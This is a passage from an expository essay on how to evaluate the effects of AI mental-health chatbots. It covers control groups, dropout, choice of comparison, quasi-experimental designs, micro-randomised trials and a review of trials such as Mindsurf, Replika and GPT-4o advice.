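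Real control groups behave similarly. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups from 107 trials of digital help for depression. Within eight weeks these groups improved by 0.36 standard deviations on average. Groups whose symptoms were severe at the start improved by 0.57, moderate groups by 0.32, and mild groups by 0.12, which was not clearly different from zero. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern. The invented waiting group improved by 0.9 points, or 0.45 standard deviations. That is plausible for people who enrol in distress, although the waiting-list groups in these trials averaged only 0.23.

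An agent that judges itself by before-and-after scores will seem most effective with the people who started worst. It can also misread weekly changes. If it sends a breathing exercise whenever a user's distress rating jumps by two points, the rating will usually fall the next week, with or without the exercise. If it sends congratulations after unusually good weeks, the congratulations will seem to do harm.

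Answering the questions may itself help. In *Two in one*, a 2025 trial of an online programme for chronic pain and depression, the waiting group improved notably, and one suggested reason was that tracking symptoms makes people reflect on them. Tong and colleagues found that groups who received regular monitoring had improved by 0.52 standard deviations between weeks 9 and 24, compared with 0.29 for groups on waiting lists, but the higher figure comes from only four small groups. In the assistant's trial, both groups give weekly ratings, so any such benefit cancels out.

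Published recovery rates are a poor substitute for a control group. *Outcomes from a pilot psychological therapies service for UK military veterans*, an evaluation without a control group, compares its improvement rate of 57% with remission rates for untreated depression of 23% within three months and 32% within six. The veterans may have differed from the untreated patients in many ways. The 57% also counts only those who completed treatment, and people whom the treatment wasn't helping may have been more likely to drop out, which would inflate the rate.

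### Missing answers

People leaving could spoil the assistant's trial too. Suppose that only 700 of the 1,000 assisted people reply in week eight, averaging 5.5, while everyone on the waiting list replies because they want their place. If the silent 300 stand at 6.5, then

assisted group's mean = 0.7 × 5.5 + 0.3 × 6.5 = 5.8

and the effect is 5.8 − 6.1 = −0.3, half of what the replies suggested. If the silent 300 stand at 7.5, the effect is zero. The most cautious evaluator would assume only that their mean lies somewhere between 0 and 10, which allows any effect from −2.25 to +0.75. That range is 3 points wide, while the interval for chance was only 0.36 points wide, and recruiting more users would narrow only the interval for chance.

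A trial that loses 30% of its participants isn't unusual. In the control groups that Tong and colleagues pooled, about 80% of people on average were still answering at the end of the treatment period. Dropout can bias the comparison even when both groups lose the same share. The assisted group might lose people whom the assistant has annoyed, while the waiting group loses people who have recovered and no longer want a place. Even with a reply rate of 70% in each group, the remaining assisted people would then seem healthier than their group as a whole, and the remaining waiting people would seem less healthy than theirs.

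Evaluators can limit this bias by keeping everyone in their randomly assigned group, including users who never wrote to the assistant, and by following up with a random sample of those who didn't reply. Suppose staff reach 60 of the 300 by phone. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the mean for those who didn't reply has a standard error of 2 ÷ √60 = 0.26. Because they make up 30% of the group, this adds an error of only 0.3 × 0.26 = 0.08 to the group's mean. The calls would replace a 3-point range of guesses with an error about as large as that from the original draw. Staff should also call some of the 700 who replied, in case people give different ratings by phone.

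### Compared with what

Holland insisted that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The −0.6 is the assistant's effect relative to waiting for it, and using a different comparison group would measure a different effect. In this table, the assistant is the same in every row and its users average 5.5. The other means are invented.

| What the other 1,000 people get | What the operator learns | Their mean in week eight | Effect of the assistant |
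| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A place eight weeks later | Whether having the assistant now beats waiting for it | 6.1 | −0.6 |
| Usual care, such as a doctor or a helpline | Whether it improves on what people can already get | 5.9 | −0.4 |
| Equal attention: as many friendly messages, without exercises or advice | Whether its content adds anything to the contact | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| A trained human helper who writes as often | Whether it could stand in for a person | 5.2 | +0.3 |

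Treatments tend to look more effective when compared with waiting lists than with usual care. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials with 41,480 participants. Therapy outperformed waiting lists by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63, and the gap remained after they adjusted for other differences between the trials. Patients in therapy improved about equally in both kinds of trial, so the difference came from the control groups, which improved by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 under usual care. People on a waiting list lack usual care and may also put off changing anything until their turn comes.

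Tong and colleagues doubt that being on a waiting list does harm, because their waiting-list groups improved. But a waiting list could slow recovery without stopping it. Settling the question would require a comparison with people who neither received nor expected treatment, and they concede that they had no such groups.

Online, the pattern sometimes reverses. *Social-Media-Based Mental Health Interventions*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found larger effects against usual care and active alternatives than against waiting lists, possibly because people who sign up through an advertisement find other help while they wait. People waiting for the messaging assistant can use a free chatbot in the meantime, so the operator should ask them what else they are using. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, likewise tells evaluators to document precisely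 what "business as usual" consists of before an AI system arrives. Researchers often neglect this. Only two of the 44 usual-care studies that Tong and colleagues examined described the care in detail.

A waiting-list control is also hard to justify to users when software could serve everyone at once. The protocol for a 2026 Norwegian trial, *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Tankevirus and Grubl Mental Health Apps*, gives this as one reason for using a placebo app instead. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities* (2026) argues that a good comparator should match the technology in structure, attention, credibility and users' expectations. It cites a study in which collections of popular online content did almost as well as purpose-built tools, differing by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

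Smaller effects take larger trials to detect. The operator needs about 175 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of −0.6, and about 6,300 in each group for the same chance of detecting an effect of −0.1. Usual care is probably the best comparison for deciding whether to offer the assistant at all, because that is what people would otherwise have. Equal attention is the better comparison for deciding whether to keep the exercises.

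### When users affect one another

The calculation so far assumes that a waiting person's rating doesn't depend on who else has the assistant. But a woman who has the assistant might teach the breathing exercise to her brother on the waiting list. If he improves too, the gap between the groups narrows and the trial understates the effect.

Competition between users has the opposite result. Suppose the assistant urges 100 of its users to book with a free counselling clinic that is nearly full, and each ends up 3 points better off. Those places would otherwise have gone to 100 people in the waiting group, who each end up 3 points worse off as a result. Mean distress falls by 0.3 in the assisted group and rises by 0.3 in the waiting group, so the trial records an effect of −0.6, although total distress has not changed. The *Magenta Book* calls this displacement, and an agent that looked only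 at the trial would go on to cause more of it.

Randomising whole groups instead of individuals helps when the assistant's effects spill over from one person to another. The evaluator could randomise households, so that a brother and sister both have the assistant or both wait, or towns, if people are competing for places at a clinic that serves one town. The group has to be big enough to contain the spillover. In the clinic's case, the evaluator would also have to measure townspeople who never enrolled, since they compete for places too.

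Assigning whole towns makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same town resemble each other and so each person adds less information. With *m* people per group and a correlation of ρ between members of the same group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 40 towns with 50 users each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, which raises the standard error from 0.09 to 0.13 and widens the interval to between −0.85 and −0.35. An operator that plans to reach every town eventually can randomize the order in which towns get the assistant, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. Each town serves as a comparison until it gets the assistant, but the analysis has to account for the season, since more towns have the assistant in the later weeks.

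### When chance cannot decide who gets help

An operator that can't refuse anyone access can still randomise encouragement, one of three options in the UK government guidance, alongside randomising access and its timing. Suppose that everyone may use the assistant and a random half get a reminder. If 50% of the reminded people use it and 20% of the others do, and the reminded people average 0.15 points less distress, the estimated effect of using it is −0.15 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = −0.5 points. This holds only if the reminder changes distress solely by getting people to use the assistant, and not by making them feel that somebody cares. The estimate also applies only to people who use the assistant because of the reminder, and they may differ from those who would have used it anyway.

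If the assistant has already launched, evaluators need a comparison group that chance didn't create. *Difference in differences* compares changes over time. Suppose that the assistant launched in Leeds, where distress among people seeking help fell from 7.0 to 5.5, and not in Sheffield, where it fell from 6.6 to 5.8. The estimate is

(5.5 − 7.0) − (5.8 − 6.6) = −0.7

The cities may start at different levels. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book Annex A* explains that the method assumes their ratings would have kept moving in parallel if nobody had intervened. If the ratings were already converging before the launch, that assumption is doubtful. Evaluators can also repeat the calculation with a pretend launch date two months earlier, and an apparent effect at that date suggests a problem with the comparison. Even if both checks find no problem, a factory closure in Sheffield the week after the real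 launch could still distort the estimate.

The UK government guidance describes a hypothetical pilot in which 300 GP practices volunteer to use an AI system that warns of flare-ups in chronic lung disease. Practices with sicker patients may have been keener to join, so the evaluators match about 13,000 pilot patients with patients elsewhere of similar age, severity and other traits. They then compare how admissions changed in each group, and find 10% fewer hospital admissions with the AI system. Matching can only account for traits recorded in the data. If practices volunteered after an unusually bad winter, they would have improved faster anyway through regression to the mean, and the evaluators would wrongly attribute that improvement to the AI system.

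Under a *cut-off rule*, everyone at or above a threshold gets the assistant, and the evaluator compares people just above the threshold with people just below it. HM Treasury traces the method to a 1960 study of scholarships, which compared students who had narrowly passed a qualifying test with those who had narrowly failed. For example, the assistant might go to people who score 15 or more on the PHQ-9. If the pattern among people below 15 predicts a week-eight distress rating of 6.4 at the threshold, and those just over it average 5.9, the estimated effect is −0.5. The method assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at 15. Unusually many 15s and few 14s would suggest that applicants or the assistant had raised scores to meet the threshold. Even a sound estimate applies only near the threshold, so it is a poor guide to the effect on someone who scores 25.

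When only one place launches the assistant, evaluators can build a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other places that followed the same path beforehand. In the standard example, a study of California's tobacco programme, researchers combined other states to match California's cigarette sales from 1970 to 1988. Suppose that a mix of 60% Sheffield and 40% Hull closely tracked distress in Leeds for two years before the launch there. In week eight, Sheffield is at 5.8 and Hull at 6.3, so the synthetic Leeds is at 0.6 × 5.8 + 0.4 × 6.3 = 6.0. The real Leeds is at 5.5, so the estimated effect is 5.5 − 6.0 = −0.5. The method assumes that the old relationship would have continued without the assistant. The estimate is less credible if the match was poor before the launch, or if the gap is just as large between a city that never had the assistant and its own synthetic version.

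The estimated effect of the Leeds launch is −0.7 by one method and −0.5 by another, and larger samples would not show which method's assumption is correct.

Without a comparison group, evaluators can only weigh rival explanations. In another hypothetical case from the guidance, a department overhauls its website and adds an AI chatbot two months later. User satisfaction rises more after the chatbot than after the overhaul, so the evaluators conclude that the chatbot contributed more. This inference is reasonable but weak, because the overhaul might have taken more than two months to improve satisfaction.

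### The order of the work

The UK government guidance puts most of the work before launch. Applied to the messaging assistant, it comes to roughly this:

1. The operator writes down how the assistant should reduce distress and what else it might do, such as keeping people from calling friends. The guidance suggests a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine that the project has failed and explain why.
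2. It collects baseline ratings before anyone has the assistant, and records what help people already get.
3. It considers random assignment first, and turns to the other designs only if it can't randomise access, timing or encouragement.
4. It fixes the comparison group, the sample size for each important kind of user, and the analysis. The 2026 update to the *Magenta Book* also recommends registering such plans in advance, according to the UK Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026).
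5. It tests the assistant on a few people, then in a larger pilot, and only then offers it widely.
6. It repeats the full evaluation when the assistant or its surroundings have changed substantially.

An adaptive agent complicates this plan because a trial works best on an intervention that stays the same. The operator could freeze the assistant for eight weeks, or let it keep adapting and treat the adaptation process as the intervention. In the second case, the −0.6 describes the assistant as it changed over those eight weeks, not the final version. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* suggests a cycle of one impact evaluation to establish a baseline, quick randomised comparisons between versions, and another impact evaluation once enough has changed.

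The quick comparisons can't replace the full ones, because they show which version is better but not whether either is better than having no assistant. If free chatbots improve over the next year, people without the assistant might average 5.6 in week eight instead of 6.1. If the assistant's users still averaged 5.5, its effect would have shrunk from 0.6 points to 0.1, even though it had become no worse and every new version had done better than the one before.

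## What trials of AI support have found

In the invented trial, the messaging assistant lowered distress by 0.6 points compared with a waiting list. This is an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, since ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 2. A real trial of an AI mental-health app in Mexico found an effect of almost the same size. Trials that compared a chatbot with another activity, such as word games or a daily journal, found no lasting benefit.

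### Against a waiting list

*The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports the Mexican trial, which tested an app called Mindsurf. The app has a mood diary, guided exercises and an AI agent trained in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and return to activities that lift their mood. The researchers recruited 1,964 women with at least mild distress through Facebook and Instagram. They gave a randomly chosen half free access and asked the rest to wait six months.

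On an index of depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing, the women with the app did better than those waiting by about 0.30 standard deviations after one and two months and by 0.25 after six, or 0.29 overall. With about 980 women in each group, the 95% margin of error for a single comparison is roughly 0.09 standard deviations either way. Over the six months, 50% of the women with the app had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those waiting.

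The women knew whether they had the app, so some of the reported gain could come from wanting to please the people who provided it. Angelucci and colleagues checked for this in several ways. They told a random subset of respondents what the study was meant to show, and the effect was no larger among them. It was also no larger among women who had seemed especially keen to give socially acceptable answers at the start. The wish to please therefore probably doesn't explain most of the result.

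An effect of waiting is harder to rule out. Women with the app were 35% more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month. Angelucci and colleagues suggest that the app made therapy more useful or easier to seek, but women who expected a free app in six months may also have put off looking for a therapist, which would produce the same gap. The researchers estimate that, either way, the extra therapy explains less than half of the improvement.

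*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau) describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reports that Therabot reduced all three kinds of symptom more than a waiting list did. If the three conditions were equally common, each comparison had only about 35 people per group and a margin of error of nearly half a standard deviation either way.

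Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) publicises average reductions of 51% in depressive symptoms, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These are reductions among people who used Therabot, so they include any improvement that would have happened without it. Similarly, the messaging assistant could be advertised as having a 21% fall in distress, although its effect compared with the waiting list was only 9% (0.6 ÷ 7.0).

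The Therabot researchers also warn that, without clinician oversight, chatbots like theirs can become dangerous to people in crisis. A trial of this size provides little evidence about that risk. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a group of 100 users would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

AI support may improve wellbeing in people who are not in distress. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 students at three US institutions to either Flourish, an app with a wellbeing chatbot, or a waiting list. After six weeks, the students with the app reported more positive feelings, by 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval about 0.12 to 0.54). They also did slightly better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing. Their depression, anxiety and stress did not change detectably.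 Based on these results, an agent could keep Flourish's methods to improve wellbeing, but would have no good reason to keep them to reduce suffering.

Even the gains are uncertain. The study tested about a dozen outcomes, and for the six that improved over time, the probability of seeing such a trend if the app did nothing was between 2% and 5%. A strict correction for twelve tests would lower the threshold to 0.05 ÷ 12, or about 0.4%, which none of the six would meet. Still, six such results are far more than the one or so that chance would usually produce, although the outcomes overlap and so tend to rise together. Two of the study's authors work for the company that makes Flourish and a third holds shares in it, but researchers without such ties collected the data. Cachia and colleagues accept that some of the effects could have come from participants feeling supported or guessing what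 the researchers hoped to find.

### Against another activity

An evaluator can address some of these doubts by giving the comparison group something too. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a *JAMA Network Open* trial of 400 people from racial and ethnic minorities across the United States who were pregnant or caring for an infant under six months old. Half could use a maternal health chatbot, and half received monthly children's books. After a year, the groups' anxiety scores differed by 0.10 points on a 21-point scale (95% interval −0.77 to 0.96), and their depression scores differed by −0.23 points on the PHQ-9 (−1.05 to 0.59).

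These intervals are narrow enough to make it very unlikely that the maternal chatbot lowered depression by as much as Mindsurf did, which was about 1.5 points on a nearly identical questionnaire. But the maternal chatbot's users did not have to be distressed to join, and it may have been a different kind of tool. FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, a registry entry with the same entry criteria and the same children's books, describes Rosie, an educational chatbot that answers health questions. Those answers could be useful to a new mother without making her less depressed.

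The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much larger trial of ordinary advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people from a representative UK sample talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies and received advice about those. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

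Discussing a problem left people slightly worse off immediately afterwards than discussing hobbies did, by 0.09 on a combined score from ten questionnaires (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At follow-up they were 0.02 worse off, with an interval from 0.07 worse to 0.04 better. About 95% of participants came back, so missing answers are unlikely to have hidden a benefit.

Luettgau and colleagues write that the conversations temporarily boosted wellbeing. But both groups talked to an AI, so the trial only compares discussing a personal problem with having a friendly chat. Without a group that had no conversation, the researchers can't tell how much of the boost the AI caused.

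The control group also helped in judging harm. By the follow-up, about 6% to 8% of participants had got noticeably worse on short screening tests for depression or anxiety. The rate was much the same among those who had asked for personal advice as in the control group, who had talked about gardening or football. Without that comparison, the worsening might have looked like harm from the advice.

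In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular chatbot designed more for company than advice, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between groups is about 0.31 standard deviations, so the trial could have missed a benefit as large as Mindsurf's or a harm of the same size.

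In a Canadian trial reported in *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, Li (2025) randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a chatbot called Sam that Li and her collaborators had designed to be supportive, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person were less lonely afterwards. The study later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness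 Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

The comparison with the journal matters as much as the comparison with the stranger, because without it Sam's 2% might have looked like a small benefit. The human peers had some advantages that better chatbot replies could not match. They were on the same campus, were probably looking for friends too, and could end up meeting the student for coffee. Each pairing could also help two lonely people at once. The result may not apply to a 50-year-old who texts a stranger in another city.

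### Against giving AI up

As AI use spreads, researchers will find fewer people who don't already use it, but they can ask users to stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked dozens of AI sites and checked for new ChatGPT conversations.

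Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for longer. The published p-value implies a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.19. Two weeks after the study, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations (about 0.03 to 0.30). The group that gave up AI for longer also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help instead of AI. Their emotional state and general wellbeing did not change detectably.

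Uneven dropout may have exaggerated the effect. The long abstainers could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group only $5.71, which probably helps explain why 86% of the long abstainers completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. If contented, busy people were the most likely to leave the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the full group. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they weighted the data to account for dropout, but such weights can correct only for differences the researchers recorded.

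The long abstainers may also have changed how they answered the questions. At the follow-up, they reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the other group, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, there was no clear difference in use. The records are noisy and could hide a real difference. Still, people who have given something up for two weeks may want to believe, and to report, that it changed them, and this could have affected the loneliness scores, which were also self-reported.

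This was also not a test of emotional support. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of participants, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. To join, people also had to accept $40 a week to give up AI, and someone who relies on a chatbot to get through lonely evenings would probably have refused.

### A year with AI companions

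Trials of companion chatbots have lasted weeks, though people can stay attached to them for years. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them (37%) again about a year later. Users who chatted intensively at the start tended to still do so, and they used the chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. Those who kept up heavy use reported lower wellbeing and spent less time with other people. The links were weak. Early use one standard deviation above average predicted wellbeing about 0.03 standard deviations lower a year later, through continued heavy use.

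The survey can show that habits of use last and that heavy use often comes before a more personal relationship with a chatbot, but not that chatbots lowered anyone's wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later wellbeing in the same survey, so the order of events is unclear. If a woman's closest friend moved abroad, the move alone might make her feel worse, see fewer people and chat more with a character.

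The 63% who did not return make this harder still. Most people who took the first survey had since left the platform used for recruitment. Those who returned had started with lower wellbeing and less intensive use than those who did not. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such recorded differences but could not know how the others had fared. Some may have stopped taking surveys because their lives had improved, and others because they were too unwell.

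Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, compared changes in the language of Reddit posts by 3,451 active Replika users with changes among similar people who did not use companion chatbots. After users first posted about Replika, they wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more about other people. Guingrich and Graziano found no such harm when they randomly assigned people to use Replika. We cannot tell from these two studies why the results differ. People may turn to Replika as their lives are getting worse, which matching on earlier posts might not capture. Or the participants in the randomized trial, who were paid to use Replika for ten minutes a day for three weeks, may have used it too little to form a harmful attachment.

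### Why the results differ

The table leaves out Therabot because Dartmouth's percentages are not differences between groups.

| AI tested | Compared with | Users | Last measurement | Difference between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mindsurf | Waiting list | 1,964 distressed women in Mexico | 6 months | Mental health better by 0.25 standard deviations |
| Flourish | Waiting list | 486 US students | 6 weeks | More positive feelings; no change in depression |
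| Maternal health chatbot | Children's books | 400 expectant and new parents | 12 months | None detected in depression or anxiety |
| GPT-4o on a personal problem | GPT-4o on hobbies | 2,302 UK adults | 2 to 3 weeks | None detected in wellbeing |
| Replika | Word games | 155 US adults who finished | 3 weeks | None detected in loneliness |
| Sam | One-sentence journal | 296 students in Canada, across three groups | 2 weeks | None in loneliness |
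| AI assistants in general | Giving them up for two weeks | 625 US ChatGPT users | 4 weeks | Loneliness higher by 0.16 standard deviations with continued use |

The pattern by comparison group fits the gap that Cuijpers and colleagues found between psychotherapy trials with waiting lists and those with usual care. That gap, 0.32 standard deviations, is large enough to account for Mindsurf's whole effect. Mindsurf might still outperform a good alternative, because its trial differed from the others in more than the comparison group. For example, its users were more distressed than those in the maternal trial, its chatbot was built for therapy, its follow-up was shorter, and it took place in a different country. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the two trials found a benefit.

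To measure how the choice of comparison group affects the result, a single trial has to include both comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) did this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. But with about 60 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is about 0.35 standard deviations, so a pilot of this size can detect only large differences.

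The kind of user probably matters. Depression improved among Mindsurf's users, who had to be distressed to take part, but stayed about the same among Flourish's students, who didn't have to be. A student who scores 3 on a depression questionnaire has little room to improve. Cachia and colleagues found no clear difference in how much students gained based on their mental health at the start, but their sample had few very distressed students, so this is a weak test.

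The length of follow-up explains less. Mindsurf's benefit shrank only a little over six months, the dip after discussing a problem with GPT-4o disappeared within three weeks, and the effect of giving up AI was, if anything, larger at the end. These effects did not fade at a consistent rate that could be applied to the messaging assistant's eight-week result.

Access to Mindsurf reduced feelings of isolation by about 0.2 standard deviations, but giving up AI in the ChatGPT experiment also reduced them, by a smaller amount. Differences in how much people used the two products might explain why. Mindsurf's users spent an average of 242 minutes on it in six months, and they also reported going out more. Everyone in the ChatGPT experiment had been using it for at least 15 minutes a day, which adds up to 242 minutes in just over two weeks. An app used briefly may interfere less with seeing other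 people than one used every day. But this is only a guess, because the two trials also differed in product, country and users.

### Where use, liking and obedience came apart from helping

Use of Mindsurf fell sharply, but most of its benefit lasted. In the first week 82% of the women with access used it, and by the last week 10% did. *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being* (2026), Angelucci and colleagues' summary of the trial, puts the share at 22% at three months. An agent that judged itself by retention would have concluded that it was failing. Operators often treat use as a sign of benefit, and they can see it long before they know whether an agent helps.

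Angelucci and colleagues tested this directly by randomizing the women with access again after three months. One group kept the full app for another three months, while the other kept only the mood diary. Longer access increased use by 39% but produced no additional benefit. Most likely, the women learned what they needed early, such as a sleep routine or a breathing exercise, and continued it without the app. An agent rewarded for minutes of use would have had an incentive to keep them using the app.

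In the maternal trial, participants who used the chatbot more slept longer but had higher anxiety scores. Yesil notes that anxious parents may have asked more questions. Either way, an agent would be wrong to count extra questions as evidence that it was helping.

How much users liked the chatbot was no better a guide to its benefits in the Replika trial. The more human users found the chatbot, the more likely they were to say it had improved their relationships with family and friends, with a correlation of 0.71 by the last week. But how human they found it was not significantly related to their scores on the separate social health questionnaire. Some users may have noticed a benefit that the questionnaire missed, but it is at least as likely that they credited Replika with helping because they were fond of it, just as they might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot they like.

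The UK trial gives the clearest evidence that people can follow an AI's advice without becoming better off. Discussing a problem led about 16 more people in every 100 to act on the chatbot's advice than discussing a hobby did, but average wellbeing was not detectably higher in the group that discussed problems. Among 2,000 users, about 320 more people would change something in their lives because of an AI, without that gain. More than 60% of people followed the advice even when the stakes were high.

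Among people who discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more on the wellbeing score than those who didn't. Among people who got advice about their hobbies, the difference was 0.17. Perhaps acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those who were already ready to make a change were more likely both to follow advice and to feel better. An agent with only its own users' data would not have the hobby group for comparison, and would probably take the 0.11 difference as proof that its advice worked.

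In one comparison, wellbeing did rise along with the share of people who followed the AI's advice. When GPT-4o had access to people's personal details, that share rose from 73.6% to 77.7%, and wellbeing at follow-up was 0.05 higher than among people who got impersonal advice. An operator comparing only these two versions would be right to prefer the personalised one, though the people who used it were no better off than those who had talked about their hobbies.

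## Crediting single actions and shared results

The invented trial put the messaging assistant's effect at −0.6 points over eight weeks. In that time the assistant may have sent each user hundreds of messages. Some probably helped, many did nothing, and a few may have made things worse. Comparing the whole service with a waiting list can't separate the effects of individual messages. It also doesn't show how to divide credit for a user's improvement between the assistant and the doctor she was also seeing.

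### Letting chance decide each action

A *micro-randomised trial* randomly decides whether the agent acts at each *decision point*, a moment when it could either act or hold back. Suppose that at 6 p.m. each day an assistant has a one-half chance of suggesting a breathing exercise to each user, who rates her distress the next morning. Over eight weeks, 2,000 users provide 56 × 2,000 = 112,000 decision points. If the ratings average 5.9 after a suggestion and 6.0 after none, the suggestion lowers the next morning's distress by about 0.1 points.

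An ordinary trial would need about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting so small an effect. The micro-randomised trial needs fewer people because each user's evenings without the exercise serve as a comparison for her evenings with it. If ratings vary around each user's own average with a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is

1.5 × √(1/56,000 + 1/56,000) = 0.009

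or a little more if the exercise suits some users better than others. This leaves enough precision to ask when the exercise helps. The average of −0.1 might combine −0.3 on evenings when users are alone with +0.1 on evenings when they have company, in which case the assistant should stop interrupting dinner.

The quantity that such a trial estimates is the *causal excursion effect*. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, define it as

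β(t, s) = E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Iₜ = 1, Sₜ = s]

Here Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome soon after decision point t, and Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of the agent's earlier actions. The 1 stands for acting at t and the 0 for holding back. Iₜ = 1 means that acting would be appropriate at that moment, and Sₜ is the context of interest, such as being alone. The effect is the average difference that acting now makes to the next outcome for people in context s, given that the trial assigned all earlier actions by lottery. As with the average treatment effect of a whole service, only one of the two outcomes happens for each person at each decision point.

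The effect is an average over people, any part of the context that s leaves out, and all the earlier sequences of actions that the lottery produced, so it depends on the lottery. Qian and colleagues compare a schedule that sends a message every other day with one that sends four a day. People on the busier schedule may have stopped paying attention, so one more message would do little, even with identical wording. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (Lin and Qian, 2026) adds that the effect indicates whether acting more or less often than the trial's schedule in a given context would improve the next outcome. It does not compare always acting with never acting.

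### HeartSteps and two trials from 2026

Much of the work on this design has used HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages inactive adults to walk. Its first trial lasted 42 days, with five decision points a day (210 per person) at times such as lunch and the evening commute. At each one, the app randomly picked a walking suggestion (probability 0.3), a suggestion to stand up and move briefly (0.3) or nothing (0.4). The team wanted people to get two suggestions a day, but in pilot tests people missed about one a day because their phone was in a bag or coat pocket, so the team raised the average to three.

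The outcome was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Five minutes would have left too little time to act on the suggestion, and an hour would have included too much unrelated walking. The app never sent a suggestion to someone who seemed to be driving or was already walking, so the trial provides no evidence about those moments.

In a study of 44 adults, an app's suggestion to walk or stand up added 35 steps to an average of 253, a 14% gain that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A suggestion added 167 steps at the start of the study, but the effect faded. Walking suggestions added 59 steps on average, while suggestions to stand up had no detectable effect. Researchers could not have separated the effects of the two kinds of suggestion in a trial that gave half the participants the whole app.

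A later version had a decision point every five minutes. In *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm*, Meng, Dempsey and colleagues (2025) report that 82 participants had 166,742 moments when they were sedentary and available, and that the app sent messages at 10,137 of them, about 6%. To avoid pestering people, the designers aimed to send an average of half a message per four-hour block. If a block contained 20 suitable moments, each would get a probability of 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.025. But nobody knows in advance how long a person will sit still, so an algorithm had to adjust the probability during the block. It met the target on average, though not for every participant. The messaging assistant would face the same difficulty in testing a message for moments of loneliness, which are also unpredictable.

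Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues (2026), in *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth*, used the design to test an algorithm's choices. Their participants were aged 14 to 25 and had no current mental health condition. For each participant, a model predicted mood over about a day under each available exercise and favoured the one with the best forecast. At up to 210 decision points per person, the trial randomly assigned either this model or a random draw to pick the exercise.

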